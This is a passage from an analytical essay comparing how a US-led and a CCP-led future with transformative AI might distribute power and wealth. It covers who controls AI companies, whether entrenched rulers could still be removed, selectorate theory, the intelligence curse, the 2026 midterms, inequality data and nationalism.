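Private ownership gives someone outside the government a legal right to refuse its requests, and competition makes it harder for any one group to get far ahead. But a company has most of its influence before it hands over a model. Since Anthropic can't withdraw a deployed Claude, an administration that turned against the Constitution could keep using the version it had, and the company could only decline to supply a better one.

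The people who control AI companies are also a danger. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. If either man's company developed AI far ahead of its rivals, it isn't clear who inside the company could stop him from misusing it. Nationalisation would take the AI out of his control but give it to the president, who would then have roughly the same power over it as the CCP's leadership would have if it took direct charge of China's laboratories.

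Companies and governments restrain each other only while they remain separate. In 2025 Elon Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, with access to sensitive federal data systems, while owning the AI company xAI. He and Trump fell out publicly within months. A president and an AI executive who stayed on good terms would be more worrying, because the president could supply the legal authority for a seizure of power and the executive could supply the AI systems to carry it out.

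## Could a bad government still be removed once it had advanced AI?

A government's present conduct matters less if people can replace it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how a country can limit the damage bad rulers do and remove them without bloodshed, since every country gets bad rulers eventually. He thought they had spent too long asking who should rule. Even a good government that nobody can remove will have successors, and they may be bad.

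People also vote out good governments, so the power to change course has a drawback. But lock-in would make today's mistakes permanent along with today's successes, and nobody can reliably tell them apart in advance.

### How bad rule ends

Strikes and mutinies look the most vulnerable to AI, because they succeed only while rulers need people to work and fight for them. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the exports that paid for the Shah's government, which fell a few months later. If AI and robots could have run the oilfields, the strike would have achieved little.

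Troops who changed sides helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989, in each case within days. But a single refusal is rarely enough. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing in May 1989, the authorities imprisoned him and other commanders carried out the order. A dictator is in danger mainly when many soldiers refuse at once, which might never happen if his army consisted of AI systems trained to obey him.

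Every dictator eventually dies, but the regime usually survives. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The successor may still govern very differently. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death, and Mao's abandoned most of his economic programme. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor.

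Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could close this route too. An AI system could store a founder's goals in many identical copies, compare the copies to catch any drift, and keep enforcing the goals long after the founder died. This would require far more reliable alignment than anyone has achieved, so it is more a worry about superintelligence than about the AI of the next few years.

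Courts and elections depend less on whether a ruler needs people's labour, since a judge doesn't have to be economically useful for her order to be binding. But other people have to carry out the order, and a defeated president has to leave office. If only machines under his command could remove him, he could stay even though the law still required him to leave.

Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections or independent courts. They can protest, strike, or wait for the party to split or a leader to die, and AI threatens nearly all of these routes to change. Americans have more ways to remove a government, and AI threatens some of them only indirectly.

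### Whose support does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory gives a more precise account of why rulers serve some people and neglect others. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In the theory, the selectorate (*S*) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (*W*) is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

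Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend on staying in power. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the leader can pay each of them $10 million, and few would rather have better schools. If it has 50 million members, the same money comes to only $200 each, so clean water or good roads are a cheaper way to keep their support. Leaders with large coalitions therefore provide more public goods, even if they are no kinder than leaders with small ones.

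Supporters are more loyal when *W*/*S* is small, because a supporter who backs a rival can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival chose members at random, the chance of a place would be *W*/*S*. The CCP has about 100 million members, so if they were the selectorate and the leader needed only 1,000 of them, the chance would be one in 100,000. Supporters with those odds will put up with a great deal from their leader. In a democracy the ratio is closer to a half, so people can switch sides without risking much.

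Advanced AI could shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, without any change to the constitution. A leader with obedient AI in the army, police and tax offices would no longer need the generals and officials who run them now. On this theory, a leader who didn't need anyone's support would have no selfish reason to provide for people.

China's recent history fits the theory poorly, because a government with a tiny coalition has built railways and schools and presided over an enormous fall in poverty. A likely explanation is that the party also needed productive workers outside the coalition and wanted to avoid a revolt. AI could remove the need for those workers and make a revolt hopeless, so the theory might describe China better after transformative AI than it does now.

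### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their income without relying on most of their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that citizens demand less say in government when oil money keeps their taxes low, and that the money also pays for patronage and police.

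Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether income from AI goes to the state or to private companies.

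Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states educate people, keep them healthy and allow them some freedom partly because productive workers generate wealth and pay taxes. Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Once AI does the work, spending on people no longer pays for itself, and people without jobs can't strike to demand that spending.

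Oil states suggest that citizens wouldn't necessarily be destitute. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia provide their citizens with free health care and many government jobs, though citizens can't vote the ruling family out. But rulers with AI police might not have to worry about unrest, as these monarchies do.

The intelligence curse could shift the comparison between the two countries in either direction. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. If voting rights depend on the threat that ordinary people pose, those rights may not last once the threat is gone. Wei Dai, a commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, doubts that Western government will survive AGI, wherever it is first developed, and may slightly prefer a future led by the CCP.

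Retired people are a reason to doubt this. They produce little and couldn't defeat an army, yet American politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. If AI destroyed people's bargaining power as workers, Americans would still have their votes, while Chinese citizens would lose much of the informal influence they have now. The intelligence curse would then increase democracy's advantage.

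The analogy has a weakness, since pensioners live among younger people who enforce the law for them and expect to retire one day too. After transformative AI, nearly everyone might be in the pensioners' position. Votes would then decide who governs only if the people or machines enforcing election results didn't answer to whoever had just lost.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

American voters showed that they can still punish a president who tried to change the rules. On 3 November 2026, Democrats took both houses of Congress from Trump's party. By early December they had 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 260 of the 435 House seats, their most in the House since 1993, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. In exit polls reported in *US midterms* (2026), 70% of voters wanted Congress to put more checks on the president.

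The Trump administration had spent nearly two years trying to gain control over how states run elections. It sued 30 states for confidential voter records and threatened to prosecute officials who refused (Klas, *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own*, 2026). Under another plan, the Postal Service could have refused to carry an election office's ballots until the office met new federal requirements (Axios, *Trump is pulling every lever to reshape U.S. elections*, August 2026). Trump also pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts in the party's favour.

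Courts stopped most of this. In *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (2026), Bob Bauer, who was White House counsel under President Obama, cites a count of at least 34 federal district court decisions against the administration. Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the judges, and Trump had appointed eight of those. On the eve of the vote, the Supreme Court rejected an emergency request in a case against California. It ruled within a day, with no recorded dissent. The administration also had poor evidence. It claimed Nevada had thousands of non-citizens on its voter rolls, but the state's review found none.

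Election day was fairly normal. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that immigration agents did not disrupt polling places as some officials had feared. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state, and New Mexico complained that some were questioning voters. Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026), a survey taken afterwards, found that 83% of voters thought the elections had been run well, including 63% of those who voted Republican.

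A closer result might have gone differently. Klas thinks the size of the defeat left Trump without a plausible way to dispute it. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, reports that officials don't know whether their preparations deterred him. Republican members of Congress in North Carolina and Tennessee did concede after losing by about 330 and 280 votes, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). But control of the House did not depend on either seat, and a national result decided by 300 votes in one state would be a much harder test.

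There were other bad signs. Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms* (2026) reports that the administration declined to invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for the first time in more than 20 years. Klas counts 99 winning candidates who deny that past elections were honest. After the vote, the Justice Department was still pursuing a lawsuit, which Cato Institute's *It Was Failed Election Meddling, Not Absence of Election Meddling* calls meritless, over Alaska's authority to certify its Senate race.

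The election also left Trump in office. Removing him through impeachment would take 67 Senate votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats. The 2028 presidential election will be a better test of whether the people who command the army and the security agencies will give up that command.

Still, state control of elections worked as a defence in the midterms. The Constitution leaves most election rules to the states, so the president had to get past thousands of officials he couldn't dismiss. Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, a Republican, refused to hand over the state's full voter rolls and defeated the federal lawsuit that followed. Some Republicans then asked her to delay certifying the results, but the state board certified them unanimously, according to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*.

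AI wouldn't give a president legal authority over Henderson, but it could help him ignore her. FBI agents seized old ballots from one Georgia county earlier in 2026, and a president with enough machines that followed his orders could do the same in hundreds of counties at once. He would still have to expect public anger and court orders, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else could enforce those orders.

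### How long regimes last

The CCP has governed China for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communist Party (74 years) or Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (71) held power. Most one-party regimes have ended much sooner. Barbara Geddes, in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), found that they lasted nearly 23 years on average, leaving out those that foreign powers propped up. Military regimes averaged about nine years and regimes built around one person about 15.

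Rich democracies have lasted better than any of these. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is many times richer than that, but Hungary was also well above that level when V-Dem stopped classing it as a democracy in the late 2010s. Wealth may also protect democracy less if it comes from machines rather than an educated workforce.

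Modern democracies more often decline gradually than collapse suddenly. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counted 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic, 64 of them since 1994. In about 80% of these episodes, the country ceased to be a democracy. Just over half of the countries whose democracies broke down after 1994 then recovered, usually quite quickly. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country had fully recovered from a decline that lasted more than ten years.

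The 80% figure overstates how often decline ends democracy, because V-Dem counts an episode only once the damage is substantial. Countries that stopped a decline early aren't among the 99, and 54% of democracies had no such episode after 1994. Strong courts and long democratic experience also make breakdown less likely, and the United States has both. Legislatures can do little once a decline has begun, so the new Congress may not help much.

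Recovery may not last either. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined countries that had lost democracy and regained it. About 82% of those that recovered before 1994 stayed at least as democratic for five years or more. Of those that recovered later, only Mali and Malawi did, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Leaders who damage a democracy leave loyal judges and officials behind, and the opponents who replace them often like the extra powers they inherit.

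Most of those countries were poorer than the United States and had weaker institutions, so the danger to the United States is probably smaller than their record suggests. But the policy brief of January 2025 listed the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had stopped its decline, and the country's V-Dem score fell more in the next 12 months than in any other year.

### When failures can be repaired

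Even a safeguard that has a 99% chance of holding in each period, such as an army's refusal to obey unlawful orders, will probably fail eventually. The chance that it survives 459 periods is 0.99^459, or just under 1%. Those periods add up to 1,836 years if each is a four-year presidential term, but only about 38 years if AI develops so fast that the safeguard faces a new test every month.

The result changes greatly if people can repair failures. Let *r* be the share of failures that they repair before the damage becomes permanent. The chance of avoiding a permanent failure for 459 periods is then:

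(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))^459

| Share of failures repaired | Chance of no permanent failure after 459 periods |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 96% |

Repairing half of all failures helps exactly as much as preventing half of them. A country therefore doesn't need perfect safeguards if it has several that can restore one another. For example, courts can protect an election, and the winners can then protect the courts.

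The formula assumes that the risks stay constant and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Bianchi and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, because each authoritarian episode may leave a country less able to recover from another. AI could also shorten the time a country has to recover. Countries that recovered had usually halted the decline within four to six years, roughly one electoral cycle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a tenfold speed-up in technological progress, which would fit 40 years of advances into one four-year presidential term.

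Dictatorships last 23 years on average, which implies roughly a 4% chance of ending in any given year. If AI cut that chance to a tenth, the average would rise to 230 years.

### Would secure rulers relax?

Permanent rule might be gentle if secure rulers had less reason to police speech, as *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* argues. The essay imagines tiny drones that could disable anyone who turned violent, so criticism would not threaten the state. It also acknowledges that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed, but gives no data on this.

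A government that felt secure might loosen its control. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, so a government that expected no unrest might spend less on surveillance. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, in *The Strength to Concede* (2013), argue that some ruling parties in Asia allowed democracy when they were strong. Taiwan's Kuomintang ended martial law in 1987 and won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996.

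The Kuomintang relaxed its rule because it expected to do well in elections, but also because it faced an organised opposition and depended on American support. It was not secure from pressure at home or abroad. The major relaxations in the Soviet Union and China came after Stalin and Mao died, when senior officials who had feared for their lives wanted protection from another such ruler. A leader who could outlast his officials, or do without them, would not face that pressure.

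A fall in state violence can also be a sign of closer control. In its last two decades, East Germany relied less on long prison sentences and more on secretly wrecking critics' careers and friendships, while the Stasi's full-time staff roughly doubled. Anyone judging the country by its number of political prisoners would have thought it was improving. AI could make it practical to control everyone this way, and the government would then seldom need to use drones to disable people.

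Fear of revolt is only one motive for repression. Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks before the mass internments, but Uyghurs had no prospect of overthrowing the CCP. The camps were also meant to change what people believed and which language they spoke. The one-child policy had nothing to do with rebellion. If the party were completely safe from revolt, it would have less reason to silence its critics, but it would have just as much reason to try to change people it disapproved of.

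So a secure CCP might well allow more complaints about corruption or house prices than it does today. That freedom would last only as long as the leadership wanted. Chinese journalists and lawyers gained some freedom in their work in the 1990s and 2000s, then lost much of it under Xi, who is by most measures a stronger ruler than his predecessors.

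## Who inside each country would share in the wealth?

People could live fairly well under a government they can't remove if it shared its wealth with them. The case for China relies partly on the hope that its government would do this (C2), while some defenders of the United States hope that American voters would demand a share. Both hopes are predictions about what happens once most people's work is worth little to employers.

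### How AI could move income from workers to owners

Suppose a company pays an accountant $80,000 a year, and can then rent an AI system that does the same work for $5,000. If the company has few competitors, its shareholders keep most of the $75,000 it saves. If its competitors rent the same system, they cut their prices and customers gain instead. The AI supplier may also raise its fee, and the firms that sell it chips and electricity may take part of the increase. The accountant has to find other work, because no employer will pay much more than $5,000 for work AI does just as well.

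American workers receive roughly 60% of national income as pay and benefits. If AI doubled national income but cut their share to 20%, their total pay would fall by a third, while owners' income would quadruple. At that share, national income would have to triple for workers to earn as much as before.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation displaces workers from some tasks, but that a richer economy also creates new tasks that only people can do. Transformative AI could do most of the new tasks too, so they might not protect workers as they have in the past. Wages might still hold up in jobs where customers want a person, such as nursing or teaching small children, or where an otherwise automated process still needs a person for one step.

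People without wages or shares would depend on the government. It could tax the profits and pay people an income, provide free services such as health care, or own part of the AI companies and distribute the dividends. If it did none of these, most people could have almost nothing, even in a very rich economy.

### Who has the money now

The World Inequality Database combines tax records, household surveys and national accounts to estimate how each country's income and wealth are distributed. Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *World Inequality Report 2026*, give these shares for 2024:

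| Share held by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%: income | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Top 10%: income | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| Bottom half: income | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| Top 1%: wealth | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| Top 10%: wealth | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| Bottom half: wealth | 1.0% | 6.3% |

Income here means income before income tax, including pensions and unemployment insurance but not most other benefits. Wealth means what individuals own minus what they owe.

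Wealth is distributed in China much as it is in the United States, even though China's ruling party calls itself communist. The main difference is that the bottom half holds a larger share in China. Most Chinese families own a home, often because they bought it cheaply when the state sold off urban housing in the 1990s or built it on village land, while many poorer Americans rent and have debts.

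Americans are also much richer on average. After adjusting for prices, average income is about €47,400 a year in the United States and €14,400 in China. The shares in the table therefore imply about €12,700 for a person in the bottom half in the United States and €3,900 in China. (The country pages of the report list averages half this size, which don't fit the shares on the same pages.)

The Chinese figures are much less reliable. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues score the quality and availability of inequality data out of 20, and give the United States 15.5 and China 7. Where records are missing, the database extrapolates from other years or countries, as Our World in Data explains. China publishes little tax data, and rich people there have good reason to hide what they own. A difference of 0.3 percentage points in the bottom half's income share is therefore meaningless, and the true share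 of China's top 1% could be well above 15.7%.

### After taxes and benefits

The United States redistributes more income than its reputation suggests. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the bottom half received 12.5% of American income in 2014 before taxes and most benefits, and 19.4% afterwards. Much of the increase was health care rather than cash. Using different assumptions about unreported income, Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimated a far lower share for the top 1% and found that, after taxes and benefits, it had barely risen since the 1960s.

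The latest figures are less encouraging. The think tank Equitable Growth reports in *U.S. income data for 2024 shows the top 10 percent accrued the highest share of income since 2000* that the top tenth's share of disposable (after-tax) income was also at its highest. Wages had risen faster for the other 90% since 2019, but income from businesses and assets grew fast enough at the top to offset this.

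Economists often measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same income and one if a single person has all of it. American taxes and benefits reduce it from a little over 0.5 to about 0.4. China's official figure after taxes and benefits is around 0.47. The two governments calculate it differently, but China seems to be more unequal than the United States after taxes and benefits, despite similar inequality before them.

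China's taxes and public spending do little for poorer households. Its personal income tax raises only about 1% of GDP, compared with about 8% for the American federal income tax. China therefore relies more on taxes on goods, which take a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. It has no inheritance tax, and it taxes homes annually only in trials in Shanghai and Chongqing. Public spending on pensions, health and other social programmes is about 20% of GDP in the United States, and most estimates for China are around half that.

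Chinese benefits also depend on household registration, or *hukou*, which people often inherit from their parents. Around 250 million people live in Chinese towns and cities without local registration. They may have trouble getting their children into a state school or claiming local income support, though smaller cities have dropped many of these restrictions. Elderly people on the basic pension scheme, most of them rural, receive an average of just over 200 yuan (about $30) a month, while retired city employees typically receive more than 3,000 yuan. The United States also excludes many immigrants from benefits, but China restricts access for a large share of its own citizens.

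### Would China share more?

One commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* argued that the Chinese Communist Party would be more likely to spread the benefits of AI because it is at least nominally communist. In the commenter's view, American AI companies might instead own everything and leave other people on a basic income that the owners could withdraw. The commenter acknowledged that the party might also keep the benefits for itself, producing the same hierarchy with the state at the top.

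China's "common prosperity" policy has so far disciplined the rich more than it has helped the poor financially. When Xi made it a priority in 2021, Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes. The government announced a wider trial of property tax that October, then postponed it within months as the housing market weakened. Donations made to placate the government are a poor substitute for a tax, because the public has no right to the money.

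State ownership is a better reason to expect China to share the wealth. Piketty, Li Yang and Zucman estimated in 2019 that public bodies owned about 30% of China's wealth, while the American government's debts roughly cancelled out its assets. In principle, China could distribute profits from AI without raising taxes. It took a real step in that direction in 2017, when it told large state companies to transfer 10% of their state-owned shares to pension funds. But state companies have paid only a modest part of their profits to the government, and much of that has gone back into state industry. Many of China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also private.

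Chinese courts have recently given workers more protection than American law offers. The Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered him about 312,000 yuan, roughly a year's pay. Zhou wanted more and won at arbitration. The company then sued and lost, both at trial and on appeal.

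Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to perform. The appeal court held that the phrase covers events such as a merger or relocation, and that the company hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to perform. It also held that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer of reassignment. A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar result for a man who collected map data, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk to its employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court said more broadly that companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

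Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, including replacement by AI, without paying them anything. But the Chinese rulings only make replacing workers more expensive, since a worker who wins usually gets extra severance pay. They also protect only people who already have a job. A new company that uses AI from the start has nobody to dismiss, and an established one can stop hiring. China's unemployment rate in September 2026 was 18% for people aged 16 to 24 who aren't students, against 5.2% for urban workers overall, according to *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States.

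The leadership also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that this pressure and a sluggish economy leave workers vulnerable despite the rulings. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines meant to reconcile the two aims. The state news agency's summary, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (Xinhua, 2026), lists 18 tasks, including better social security for people in flexible work and "refining income distribution mechanisms".

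That last phrase is vague. The rest of the plan mostly concerns work. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes retraining, job-matching, unemployment insurance for those who qualify, and assessments of how some AI projects would affect employment. The plan encourages companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale and to give them an "unemployment buffer period" to find other work, but Rai doesn't describe any new cash payment or any penalty for companies that ignore this advice. These measures would help people move between jobs, but they would help much less if few jobs were available.

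Xi's views are a further obstacle. In a 2021 speech on common prosperity, he warned against "welfarism", by which he meant benefits generous enough to make people idle. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggested that this attitude might soften if AI produced enough wealth, because the party probably worries that larger benefits would be unaffordable. But Xi said that China should avoid excessive guarantees even once it was more developed and had more money. The commenter also pointed out that in downturns Xi's government has preferred subsidising strategic industries to giving consumers money.

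Xi's position allows exceptions. In 2025 his government introduced a national allowance of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three to encourage people to have more children. That suggests the party will pay households when doing so serves one of its aims.

### Would American voters demand a share?

The same commenter thought the United States was more likely to change direction, because millions of people who had lost their jobs to AI would still vote. Within a couple of elections, the country might adopt a universal basic income while still calling itself capitalist, much as China adopted markets after Mao while still calling itself socialist.

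American history gives this some support. Congress created Social Security in 1935, after the Depression had left about a quarter of the workforce unemployed, and Medicare and Medicaid in 1965. Within weeks of the pandemic's onset in 2020, it approved $1,200 payments to most adults and an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits. The following year it expanded a tax credit for parents, and child poverty fell to 5.2%, the lowest rate on record by the measure that counts such benefits.

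Congress then let the expansion lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. The United States showed during the pandemic that it can send nearly everyone money very quickly, but also that it may stop once the emergency is over. Unemployment caused by AI would probably be harder to treat as temporary, but it might also arrive gradually, one occupation at a time, so that people never all demanded help at once.

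Recent US policy has moved in the opposite direction. The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 extended his earlier tax cuts and reduced spending on Medicaid and food assistance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year worse off and the richest tenth about $13,600 a year better off. The law also created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. This gives every eligible baby a small stake in company profits, though families who can afford to add money will benefit most.

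Several proposals would go much further. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman suggested taxing large companies at 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares, taxing private land at the same rate, and distributing the proceeds to every adult. He thought each adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. Dario Amodei has suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. Congress has adopted neither idea. The proposals are more credible because Altman and Amodei run companies that would pay these taxes, but they risk little by supporting a tax while it has no prospect of passing.

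Alaska shows how a dividend might work. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a share of the returns every year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The payment is popular, but the governor still roughly halved it in 2016 to help close a budget deficit, and state politicians have argued over its size ever since.

Wealthy donors could stop a national dividend. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared public opinion with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of rich people and interest groups. Other political scientists re-examined the data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which is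 far from complete control. But the two groups' interests diverge most on taxing capital, and AI would give owners far more money to spend on politics. Investors and executives in the industry have already committed more than $100 million to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation.

The Democrats' new majorities in Congress are too small to override a presidential veto, so the first real opportunity for a large change is 2029. If AI took most people's jobs before then, the country would depend on a Republican president agreeing to one, as Trump did in the pandemic.

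### Dividing a windfall

A simple example shows how much depends on the method of sharing. Suppose AI adds 10% to each country's national income. This is worth about €4,740 per person in the United States and €1,440 in China. The government could leave the money to owners, in which case it would follow present wealth. It could also let the money follow present income, as counted after pensions and unemployment insurance but before income tax, or divide it equally. The average person in the bottom half would receive:

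| How the windfall is divided | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| By present wealth | €95 | €180 |
| By present income | €1,270 | €390 |
| Equally | €4,740 | €1,440 |

If owners keep the windfall, poorer Chinese people get nearly twice as much as poorer Americans, even though China's windfall per person is less than a third as large. With either of the other methods, poorer Americans get more than three times as much as poorer Chinese people. Switching from the first method to the second multiplies the payment to poorer Americans by about 13 and the payment to poorer Chinese people by about two. The choice of method matters more within each country than the choice between countries, particularly in the United States.

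The first row probably flatters China. A poor family's home doesn't entitle it to any of Alibaba's profits, and the bottom half in both countries owns very few shares. The table also leaves out what the Chinese state owns. To include this, let *w* be the bottom half's share of personal wealth, *g* the part of the windfall that the government takes through taxes or ownership, and *d* the part of the government's money that reaches the bottom half. Its share of the whole windfall is then:

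(1 − *g*) × *w* + *g* × *d*

Public ownership helps ordinary people only if they receive the income. Suppose the Chinese government takes 30% of the windfall. If it divides that money equally among its citizens, the bottom half of the population gets 19.4% of the windfall, up from 6.3% without state ownership. If it spends the money on chip factories and the army, their share falls to 4.4%.

The United States could overcome its disadvantage with a small tax. If it took about 11% of the windfall and divided it equally, its bottom half would get a 6.3% share, the same as China's bottom half would get if the state took nothing. Because the United States is richer, it would need to take only about 2% to match the €180 that each person in China's bottom half would receive.

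These figures are based on the assumption that all of the windfall stays in the country that produces it. But competition might lower prices, so that much of the windfall goes to customers instead, many of them abroad.

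## How would nationalism affect whose interests count?

A government that shared AI's wealth generously with its people could still give foreigners nothing, or decide that some residents didn't count as its people. Nationalism affects both decisions, but the word covers several attitudes.

Pride is affection for one's own country. People can love their country as they love their mother, without thinking other people's mothers are worse. A government motivated by this pride would probably look after its own citizens first, but it might willingly use any remaining resources to help others.

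A government that also believes its country is superior to others may conclude that it ought to lead them, and may treat a rival's success as a loss even when that success does not harm its own people. It might then keep AI from other countries simply to stay ahead of them.

An ethnic or religious definition of the nation mostly affects people living in the country. It can exclude people who were born there, or accept them only if they give up their language or faith. AI could then make the country very rich while part of its population got a smaller share. People can hold this view without holding the others. For example, an American white nationalist might think the United States is in a terrible state.

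### National rejuvenation

The "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" is the CCP's name for restoring the standing China had before foreign powers repeatedly defeated it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The party wants to complete it by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping described China "moving closer to center stage and making greater contributions to mankind" (quoted in Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*). So the doctrine does promise foreigners some benefit, but as a result of China becoming greater.

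Chinese schools teach this history as part of patriotic education, which the party expanded after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Asia Society's *Generation N* points out that the party has spent decades conflating love of the country with love of the regime. A citizen who opposes the party therefore risks looking unpatriotic.

China passed a law on ethnic unity in March 2026 by 2,756 votes to three, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*. The law requires schools, businesses and social organisations to promote a shared Chinese identity. AsiaNews (2026) reports that citizens are to identify with the Communist Party as well as the nation. China's ethnic minorities number more than 125 million, about 9% of the population.

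Xinhua's *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026) presents the law as a foundation for common prosperity among all 56 of China's ethnic groups. Nye (2026), in *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation*, argues that it imposes an identity centred on the Han majority and makes ethnic autonomy meaningless. Both descriptions could prove accurate. A Uyghur family might receive the same AI dividend as a Han family while its children lose the language they need to talk to their grandparents.

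### America First

Donald Trump's slogan "America First" means that the US government should put its own citizens' interests ahead of everyone else's. He told the United Nations in 2017 that other leaders should do the same for their countries. In that form, the doctrine doesn't require anyone to believe that Americans are better than other people. But PRRI's survey analysis *How Proud Are Americans of the United States* found that 74% of Americans, and 90% of Republicans, agreed that America "has always been a force for good in the world".

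Americans also disagree about who belongs to the nation. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order denying citizenship to children born in the United States whose parents were there unlawfully or temporarily. The Supreme Court struck it down on 30 June 2026. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* (2026) reports that five of the nine justices relied on the Constitution, while Brett Kavanaugh thought the order broke a federal statute. If one of the five had relied on the statute instead, Congress might have been free to change the rule.

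Citizenship could matter a great deal if it determined who received an AI dividend. The US government already makes citizenship a condition for the $1,000 it deposits in the new investment accounts for American children.

Other disputes concern ancestry and religion. JD Vance, the vice-president, has said that America is not just an idea but "a group of people with a shared history". In October 2025 the administration cut the annual limit on refugees from 125,000 to 7,500 and reserved most places for white South Africans. Recent surveys class roughly three in ten Americans as supporters of Christian nationalism or sympathetic to it. In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), Americans were divided over whether diversity is essential to the country's identity, and a smaller share than before said elected government is.

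American nativists mostly want to keep people out of the nation, whereas the Chinese government insists on including minorities on its own terms. A Tibetan might get money that an immigrant excluded by Washington might not, but she might also lose her language, which the immigrant might keep. Someone who cares mainly about income could reasonably prefer the Chinese approach, but it clearly violates minority rights. American courts have also blocked part of the exclusion, and no Chinese court can block Beijing's policies toward Tibetans.

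### How nationalistic are the Chinese?

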